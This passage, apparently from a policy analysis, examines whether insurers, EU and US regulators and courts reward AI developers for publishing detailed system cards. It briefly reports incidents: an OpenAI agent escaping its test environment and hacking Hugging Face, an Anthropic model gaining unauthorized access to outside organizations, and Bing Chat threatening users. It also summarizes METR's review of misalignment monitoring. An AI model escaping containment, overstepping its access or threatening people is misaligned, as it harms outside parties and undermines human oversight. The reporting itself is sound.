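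Trout and colleagues also recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, because one defect could affect thousands of customers. An insurer that followed this advice would have little reason to reward a deployer for choosing a better-documented model, since it wouldn't cover the failures the documentation describes. The documentation might still matter after an incident, because a published hallucination rate could be evidence of whether the model or the airline's own setup was at fault. The same report lists model cards among the forensic records that a shared database of AI incidents might hold.

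### The move to exclude AI

In April 2026, The Information reported that American state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. CSIS says that more than 60 insurance groups filed for exclusions in 2026. Most used standard wording that became available in January from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for the industry. In July, the office's parent company confirmed it was considering further exclusions for AI agents.

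W.R. Berkley, an American insurer, proposed an extremely broad exclusion for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose its cover because someone merely alleged that AI was involved. Such an exclusion doesn't reward documentation, because it applies to a deployer whether the AI's developer published 210 pages or none.

The 80% figure measures permission to exclude AI, not the share of policies that exclude it. AIG, for example, has filed for an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Many existing policies don't mention AI and probably still cover it. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies as of March 2026. This "silent" cover doesn't reward documentation either, because an insurer that hasn't priced AI risk can't offer a discount for reducing it.

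CSIS received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed private bodies to verify AI systems, and the study recommends that governments license such bodies. Its figures on exclusions come from other sources, but Fathom's interest in that recommendation may partly explain the study's alarm about exclusions. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less alarmed. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance.

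There seems to be demand for such a market. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover designed for AI threats, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. These are stated preferences about cover, so they don't show that customers would choose a better-documented model to get it.

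Early products also exclude the customers who depend most on developers' documents. AXA XL, a large insurer, added generative AI to its cyber policies in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a company that used ChatGPT didn't qualify. CSIS explains that an underwriter can check how a customer governs a model it controls, but has much more trouble when the customer can't inspect the model. A detailed system card could help with this problem.

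### Insurers that do assess AI

An executive at Gallagher Re asked a panel whether insurers should price AI liability from past lawsuits or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them", according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper. Specialists have chosen different answers. The last column below is an interpretation, because neither CSIS nor Proeve reports an insurer that accepts a published system card as evidence on its own.

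| Insurer or agency | Evidence it uses | What a system card could add |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Its own evaluation of a particular AI tool, and an agreed performance target | Background on the underlying model |
| Armilla | Experience from more than 500 evaluations of AI systems | Weaknesses to look for |
| AIUC | A certificate based on audits and repeated tests | Help for the customer in preparing for the tests |
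| Beazley | Answers to questions about how the customer governs AI | Material for some of the answers |
| Testudo | Data on AI lawsuits | Very little |

Munich Re has sold AI insurance since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target, such as an accuracy or error rate, and pays if the system performs worse. If a company promised that its software would read 95% of invoices correctly and it read only 91% correctly, the policy could cover the shortfall. One current policy covers a tool that screens mortgages, which Munich Re evaluated itself. The approach works because the risk is narrow and both sides can measure it. A frontier developer's system card covers a general-purpose model and won't contain an error rate for screening one lender's mortgages.

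Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million for problems such as hallucinations, poor performance and breaches of regulations. It evaluates a customer's whole system, so it can find mistakes that the customer introduced after buying the model. Unlike developers' documents, these evaluations may also give Armilla a growing set of comparable systems whose later claims it can track.

AIUC comes closest to selling insurance based on a document. A customer must earn a certificate under AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents, before it can buy up to $50 million of cover. The first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks, and outside evaluators repeat tests every quarter. For hallucinations, the standard calls for safeguards such as filters that check answers against source material, and the agent must also pass a test.

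The certificate is an entry requirement, but it is much harder to meet than completing a form. Companies with better test scores could pay less if AIUC used the scores to set premiums, as Trout and colleagues recommend. No public price list shows how much a better score saves.

AIUC-1 has no requirements for the company that supplies the underlying model. Suppose one customer builds a support agent on Claude and another builds one on Grok. Both agents go through the same tests, and if one model is safer, its agent should do better. The developer of the safer model would then benefit from its safety, regardless of how thoroughly the developer had documented it.

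Proeve objects that evidence isn't independent when the evaluator also sells the insurance. Trout and colleagues argue almost the opposite, saying that ordinary auditors have too little at stake, while an insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous system. Both concerns are reasonable. In AIUC's case, the policies are Beazley's, so much of the money at risk may belong to Beazley rather than to the company that issues the certificates.

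Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. A deployer might use a system card to answer a question about a model's known weaknesses, but it would still have to explain its own oversight and what it would do after an incident. The answers are hard to check, which is also the main weakness of cyber insurance.

Outside this small group, a technology company can buy professional liability insurance with AI coverage added. According to Proeve, insurers such as Hiscox and Hartford price it on revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, without assessing the model.

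### How cyber insurance treated good security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since it also covers a fast-changing technology that few underwriters can inspect. In 2012, American officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to find out which security measures worked and give discounts for them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this mostly didn't happen. Most insurers based their prices on a company's revenue and industry, so customers learned that better security would hardly change what they paid.

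Competition was part of the reason cyber insurers stopped examining customers' security closely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes how early insurers inspected security in person, then turned to light questionnaires when they were competing hard for business. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) adds that brokers and customers still press insurers to keep assessments short. An insurer that demanded and studied a 200-page document might lose the customer to one that asked for two pages.

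Insurers also couldn't tell from the questionnaires whether customers had set up their security measures properly. Proeve, a former executive at a cyber insurance agency, recalls that applicants often said they used multi-factor authentication, but that about half the time they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began to check more carefully only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. By then some had doubled or tripled their premiums.

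Discounts can make this worse by giving customers a reason to exaggerate. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) models a customer that can lie about its security and an insurer that can audit it after a claim. Suppose the premium is $30,000, customers who report strong security get 20% off, and the customer has a 2% chance of a $1 million loss. Lying saves the customer $6,000. If the insurer refuses to pay liars it catches, lying costs the customer an average of $20,000 when the insurer audits every claim, but less than $6,000 when it audits fewer than 30% of them. An insurer that rarely audits will therefore give discounts to some customers who haven't earned them.

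A published system card has an advantage here because the developer can't show each insurer a different version, and outside researchers may spot errors. But a deployer could still falsely claim to have turned on the safeguards the card describes.

Insurers sometimes have reasons not to examine their customers closely. Proeve explains that an insurer that scans a customer's network, finds a weakness and does nothing could itself be liable. Customers, in turn, worry that an insurer will use what it learns to reject a claim. Trout and colleagues describe certification as a possible basis for refusing claims, since a customer may have misrepresented its certificate or let it lapse. A company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it should tell its insurer no more than the application requires.

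Insurers also struggled to learn from claims. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers who oversee cyberattack investigations sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the record could help the other side in a lawsuit. Without those records, an insurer can't calculate how much a safeguard reduces losses, and so can't set a fair discount for it.

Trout and colleagues agree with much of this history but think AI insurers can avoid repeating it. They want insurers to share data on incidents, test systems repeatedly and measure how much each customer uses AI. They also want insurers to tie premiums to access, so that the deeper the access applicants give evaluators, the lower their premiums. This would reward companies for being transparent with a private evaluator, which they could do without publishing anything.

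Trout and colleagues' best evidence that careful underwriting works is the gap between the best and worst cyber insurers. In 2019, the share of premiums paid out in claims was 53 percentage points higher at the worst insurers than at the best, and the gap widened to 74 points during the ransomware surge in 2020. However, they ranked the insurers by that same share, so luck would have produced a gap even if every insurer had been equally careful. The sample was also small, covering only the 20 largest cyber insurers.

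In a German survey, losses at companies with cyber insurance rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' requirements may have helped, but companies that buy insurance may also have been more careful to begin with.

### Who gives discounts, and for what

Some cyber insurers charge customers with better security less. Panda and colleagues collected the pricing formulas that insurers had filed in California and found 26 that adjusted the price for a customer's revenue, industry or security measures. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, published findings from another study, in which many policies used a flat rate and only the more sophisticated ones took security measures into account. This fits Schwarcz and Wolff's account if size and industry set most of the price and security changes it only slightly.

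| Type of insurance | Advertised or reported discount | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, from Coalition | Up to 12.5% | Using a security monitoring service that Coalition has approved |
| Cyber, generally | Up to 25% | Strong security, such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups |
| Malpractice, for anesthesiologists | 15% to 25% | Adopting recommended safety practices |
| Nuclear power | Up to about 40% | Good findings in engineering safety reports |

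All of these figures except Coalition's come from Trout and colleagues. The 25% for cyber is based on two studies from 2019 and Coalition's offer, which is at most half that size. Business Insurance's *Coalition to offer premium credits for cyber control use* (2024) reports that Coalition introduced the discount for customers of its own monitoring service, so it also helped sell another Coalition product. According to Coalition's *Managed Detection and Response US*, the discount now also applies to certain services from CrowdStrike and SentinelOne. Customers may get less than the advertised maximum, because the final terms depend on their risk.

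Coalition's full discount is worth $2,500 on a $20,000 premium. Customers get it for running a service that watches for attackers, and a long security report alone would not qualify them.

Nuclear power is the most favorable precedent for detailed safety documentation, because insurers based discounts on the findings of engineering reports. But an operator whose thorough report found serious defects would presumably have paid more than one with a shorter report and a safe plant.

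Anesthesia shows how insurers can learn which practices deserve a discount. Malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled claims, studied what had gone wrong and recommended safer methods. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts give the project much of the credit. The claims were confidential, so AI insurers could do the same without developers publishing longer system cards.

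### What a discount could be worth

No public source gives the price of OpenAI's policy. If the annual premium were 5% of the $300 million of cover, it would be $15 million, and a 20% discount would save $3 million a year. The table shows the saving under other assumptions.

| Price of cover | Yearly premium | Saving at 12.5% | Saving at 20% | Saving at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $6 million | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
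| 5% | $15 million | $1.9 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| 10% | $30 million | $3.8 million | $6 million | $12 million |

The $3 million saving would pay for half of a $6 million system card. A developer that would publish a card anyway needs to recover only the cost of the extra detail, which might be $2 million per model. But it pays its premium once a year, so if it releases three models a year, it would spend $6 million on extra detail for a single $3 million saving. The saving is also less than a twentieth of the $65 million that a one-week delay might cost Anthropic in the mildest case considered earlier.

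At the same price and discount, a developer would need $6.5 billion of cover, more than 20 times what OpenAI reportedly has, to save $65 million a year. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates, so the reward could grow. For now, insurance matters little to the largest developers. Anthropic, for example, earned $300 million in less than two days in the third quarter of 2026.

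For a startup, being able to buy insurance at all may be worth more than a discount on it. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers that can't prove they have the right cover. If $10 million of cover costs a startup $500,000, a 20% discount saves it $100,000, while a large customer that insists on insurance might be worth $1 million. This gives a company like ElevenLabs a good commercial reason to get certified. Once it has the cover, though, a more detailed document won't help it meet the customer's requirement.

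A frontier developer's largest potential reward comes from lower insurance premiums for its customers. Suppose 1,000 deployers each buy $25 million of cover at 5%, and insurers take 20% off if they use a well-documented model. Each deployer saves $250,000 a year, or $250 million in total. If the developer could raise its fees enough to keep half of that, it would gain $125 million a year, enough to pay for a short delay and many system cards.

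But those 1,000 policies would cost $1.25 billion a year before the discount, and Proeve describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance today as "immaterial". Insurers would also need evidence that customers of well-documented models make fewer claims. If 5% of customers normally claimed each year, an insurer would need about 7,400 customers of well-documented models, and as many other customers, to detect a fall to 4%. It would also have to make sure the two groups used AI in similar ways.

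## Regulators and courts

Regulators can affect a developer's income far more than an insurer's discount can. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, and in June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw two models. If thorough documentation made regulators more lenient, it could easily save a developer more than it costs. So far, regulators have pursued some companies over missing documents but have shown little sign of rewarding detailed ones. Courts might reward them more, though a candid document can also help a developer's opponent in a lawsuit.

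### What Europe's code offers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to meet these requirements. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model.

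The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta hasn't signed any of it.

The benefits of signing come from the Act and the Commission's 2025 guidance. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, covers most of these benefits.

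| | Developers that signed | Developers that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | They follow the Code | They have to explain their own approach and report it to the Commission |
| Enforcement | The Commission focuses on whether they keep to the Code | They may get more requests for information |
| First year, to August 2026 | The Commission treated gaps as good-faith mistakes | The Commission made no such promise |
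| Fines | The Commission has to take their commitments into account | They have no Code commitments to count |

All of these benefits depend on signing the Code and keeping to it, so they reward meeting its requirements more than adding detail. A signatory with a 200-page system card gets the same promises as one that meets the requirements in 50 pages. The Code's text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

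In its answers to questions about the Code, the European Commission promised that, for the year before August 2, 2026, it would not reproach signatories that were still putting their commitments into practice. This leniency helped signatories less than it seems, because the Commission couldn't yet fine any developer under these rules that year.

Reduced fines could be worth more. The Act's section on penalties, published by the European Commission as *Article 101*, sets the maximum fine at 3% of the previous year's worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with yearly sales of $68 billion, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum would be about $2 billion. If such a company had a 5% chance each year of a $1 billion fine, and its commitments under the Code would reduce that fine by 20%, it would save an average of $10 million a year. That would cover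 a $6 million system card but not a one-week delay, which would cost $65 million in the mildest case considered earlier.

The 5% and 20% figures are invented, because Article 101 doesn't specify how much a commitment should reduce a fine. The article does give developers one direct reason to be thorough, by letting the Commission fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information. However, the company can give that answer in private.

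### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to start with private discussions. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and describes formal powers as an option when dialogue isn't enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler found its approach very cooperative before then.

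The European Commission sent the requests to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the questions about copyright went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal requests, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This is the clearest sign that a missing document attracts a regulator's attention.

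It is much less clear that a company would be listed for publishing a thin document. In January, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had described the disclosures as vague, and Euractiv also reported that many were sketchy. But Virkkunen didn't give vagueness as a reason for listing a company. By Virkkunen's account, a company could have stayed off the list by publishing a short summary and replying to correspondence.

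The Commission also sent questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen said that some developers didn't get these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Those developers seem to have avoided a formal request by being open with the Commission in private, which they could have done without publishing a system card.

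Sharing documents privately did not always satisfy regulators. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed afterward, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

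The incidents prompted these questions, not weak system cards. Anthropic had published long cards and signed the Code, but the Commission couldn't learn from either what went wrong in a particular test that summer. Some lawyers also argue that the Act doesn't cover models under test because it exempts research. If they're right, the exemption would protect the companies better than any document.

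Regulators could instead use published documents to decide which developers to inspect, and skip those with the best documentation. But the AI Office has only 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that it should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If it did, it would closely examine frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI however much they published.

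The record is too short to show whether signatories get better treatment. The Commission hasn't said which companies received the August requests, so outsiders can't compare signatories with the rest. Even with the full list, there may be too few developers for a useful comparison. If 80% of non-signatories and 50% of signatories received a request, a researcher would need nearly 40 companies in each group to detect the difference reliably.

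The Commission also has trouble checking what companies tell it. Uuk summarizes an open letter to European leaders from three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They say the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to verify claims such as test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. Until the Commission can verify a detailed account, it has little basis for favoring the company that wrote it over one whose account is merely confident.

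### Three state laws

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require large frontier developers to publish safety documents. The New York and Illinois entries below, and California's reporting deadline, come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
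|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Register with the state, publish a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet broadly similar duties and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year |

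California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. These are tiny amounts for the largest developers. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that expected only a fine for a missing document would rather pay it than delay a launch by a day. In practice, it would also have to consider bad publicity, further violations and customers that refuse to buy from a company breaking the law.

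A legal minimum removes much of the advantage of having a safety framework. Before 2026, a developer with a framework could point out that a rival had none. Once every large developer in California has to "clearly and conspicuously publish" one, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters, buyers learn nothing from the fact that a framework exists. A developer can still stand out by publishing a better one, but only if buyers can tell that it is better. Illinois's audits may help buyers do this, but like certificates, the audits could also give purchasing teams a reason not to read the system card.

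Developers that document their models early save some money when a law starts to require documentation. Suppose a rival that starts from nothing spends $6 million on its first compliant documents, while a developer that already publishes system cards spends $1 million adapting them. The early documenter saves $5 million, but if it published three $6 million cards before the law required any, the saving offsets only part of the $18 million it had already spent.

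A developer may benefit more if its documentation shapes the law. If legislators copy its existing practices, the developer hardly has to change, while its rivals have to catch up. SB 53 requires the kind of safety framework that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already published voluntarily. But developers also influence laws by lobbying, and legislators can copy a short framework as easily as a long one.

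SB 53, like the federal purchasing memo M-26-04, gives developers a reason to be vague. The state can fine a company for failing to follow its own framework, so a gap like the one between xAI's limit on dishonesty and its coding model's score could now be evidence of a violation. A company would be much safer if its framework promised only to "take dishonesty seriously", but that framework would be much less useful to everyone else.

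An early dispute under the law was about this kind of promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. The group could make this accusation only because the framework was specific enough for an outsider to check. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

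The best-known cases of missing documents happened before these laws applied. xAI launched Grok 4 before SB 53 became law and a few weeks before the AI Act's duties for such models began. Orrick notes that models already on the European market when those duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's copyright requests are the closest to enforcement against a missing document so far, and they sought information rather than imposing a penalty.

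### Federal restrictions in 2026

The American government has much stronger tools than a $1 million fine. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

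Avoiding such an order could be very valuable. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $11.6 billion, or $890 million a week. If the two models brought in 20% of that, and customers bought nothing else from Anthropic instead, 19 days without them would have cost about $480 million. The real loss was probably smaller, because many customers could switch to an older Claude model. But even a tenth of that would pay for several system cards.

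There is no sign that Anthropic's long cards protected it. They may have helped in ways outsiders can't see, such as by getting the models back sooner. This is hard to check because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A thorough card could plausibly speed up a government review. If the review was holding up a launch, finishing it a week sooner would save the developer at least $65 million under the earlier assumptions. The developer could get the same benefit by giving the card to officials without publishing it.

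Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its safety positions could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", but the warning is about what might happen, and companies tend to list every risk they can think of. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages.

The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk but not OpenAI or Google, which also publish system cards and safety frameworks. This suggests that officials objected to Anthropic's advocacy and its limits on military use, rather than to its safety documentation.

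The June restrictions probably had more to do with the models' capabilities than with Anthropic's politics. If officials had only wanted to punish Anthropic for its politics, they would have had no reason to ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Politics or differences between the models might explain why OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order.

A system card that reports strong hacking abilities could give officials a reason to restrict the model. But officials who have access to the model before release can find those abilities themselves, so leaving them out of the card might not help the developer much and would damage its credibility.

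### When documents become evidence

Lawyers often advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote a legal guide's warning about an engineer's email describing a design flaw "in the hands of an opposing attorney". They argue that companies in dangerous industries will suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep such records and lets outsiders examine them. They say voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem because companies can choose to reveal only what makes them look good.

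Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. A report would have helped other researchers, but it wasn't in the company's interest.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire in a collision. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the tank was vulnerable. The case shows why lawyers worry about keeping such records, but Ford also lost because it had decided against inexpensive changes that would have made the tank safer. If Ford had run the same tests and then fixed the tank, the records would have helped its defence.

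Published AI documents have already appeared in lawsuits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. They compare successive versions and allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on conversations about self-harm. Plaintiffs would find it harder to make this accusation against a company that had never published such rules, at least until a court ordered it to hand over its internal instructions.

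Keeping safety results private gives a developer limited legal protection, because the other side in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal records, including unpublished test results. The developer could avoid creating this evidence only by not running the test or not writing down the result, which would make its model harder to fix. Not publishing mainly makes it less likely that someone will find grounds to sue.

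Critics can use documents without going to court. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

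A journalist or a rival's sales team can quote that phrase and leave out METR's agreement with the main conclusion. A developer that publishes no risk report avoids such a review.

METR's review also gives some support to Casper and colleagues. Anthropic had left certain examples out of the public version, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, such as security, but even a developer that publishes a great deal can give readers too favorable an impression. However, Anthropic published a 56.87% success rate for attacks on its own model, which a company that consistently suppressed bad news would not have done.

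The best reply to the lawyers' warning is that records can prove a company was careful. Negligence cases often depend on whether a company took reasonable precautions, and it can show this more easily with dated test results and an account of what it did about them. The nuclear industry research that Kierans and colleagues cite supports this view. The text of SB 53, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), also refers to developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Documentation can also count against a developer, because one that describes a risk in a system card can hardly argue later that nobody could have foreseen it.

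Whether records help therefore depends on how often the developer acts on what it finds. Suppose it faces a $100 million claim and has a 50% chance of losing without good records. If its records show that it found the danger and fixed it, the chance falls to 30% and its expected loss falls by $20 million. If they show that it found the danger and ignored it, the chance rises to 80% and its expected loss rises by $30 million. With these invented numbers, thorough records save money on average as long as the developer ignored the danger in fewer than 40% of such claims. Punitive damages like Ford's would lower that threshold.

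By this reasoning, good records should help a careful developer and hurt a careless one. However, the benefit comes from records of what the developer did. Many of these never appear in a system card, but a court can use an internal test log just as well as a published report.

Casper and colleagues propose a rule that would let courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of other developers, which would make the reward depend more directly on quality. A developer with a thin account of its risks would look worse than a rival with a thorough one, so each would have a reason to match the best. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined in February 2025 (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US) had adopted such a rule.
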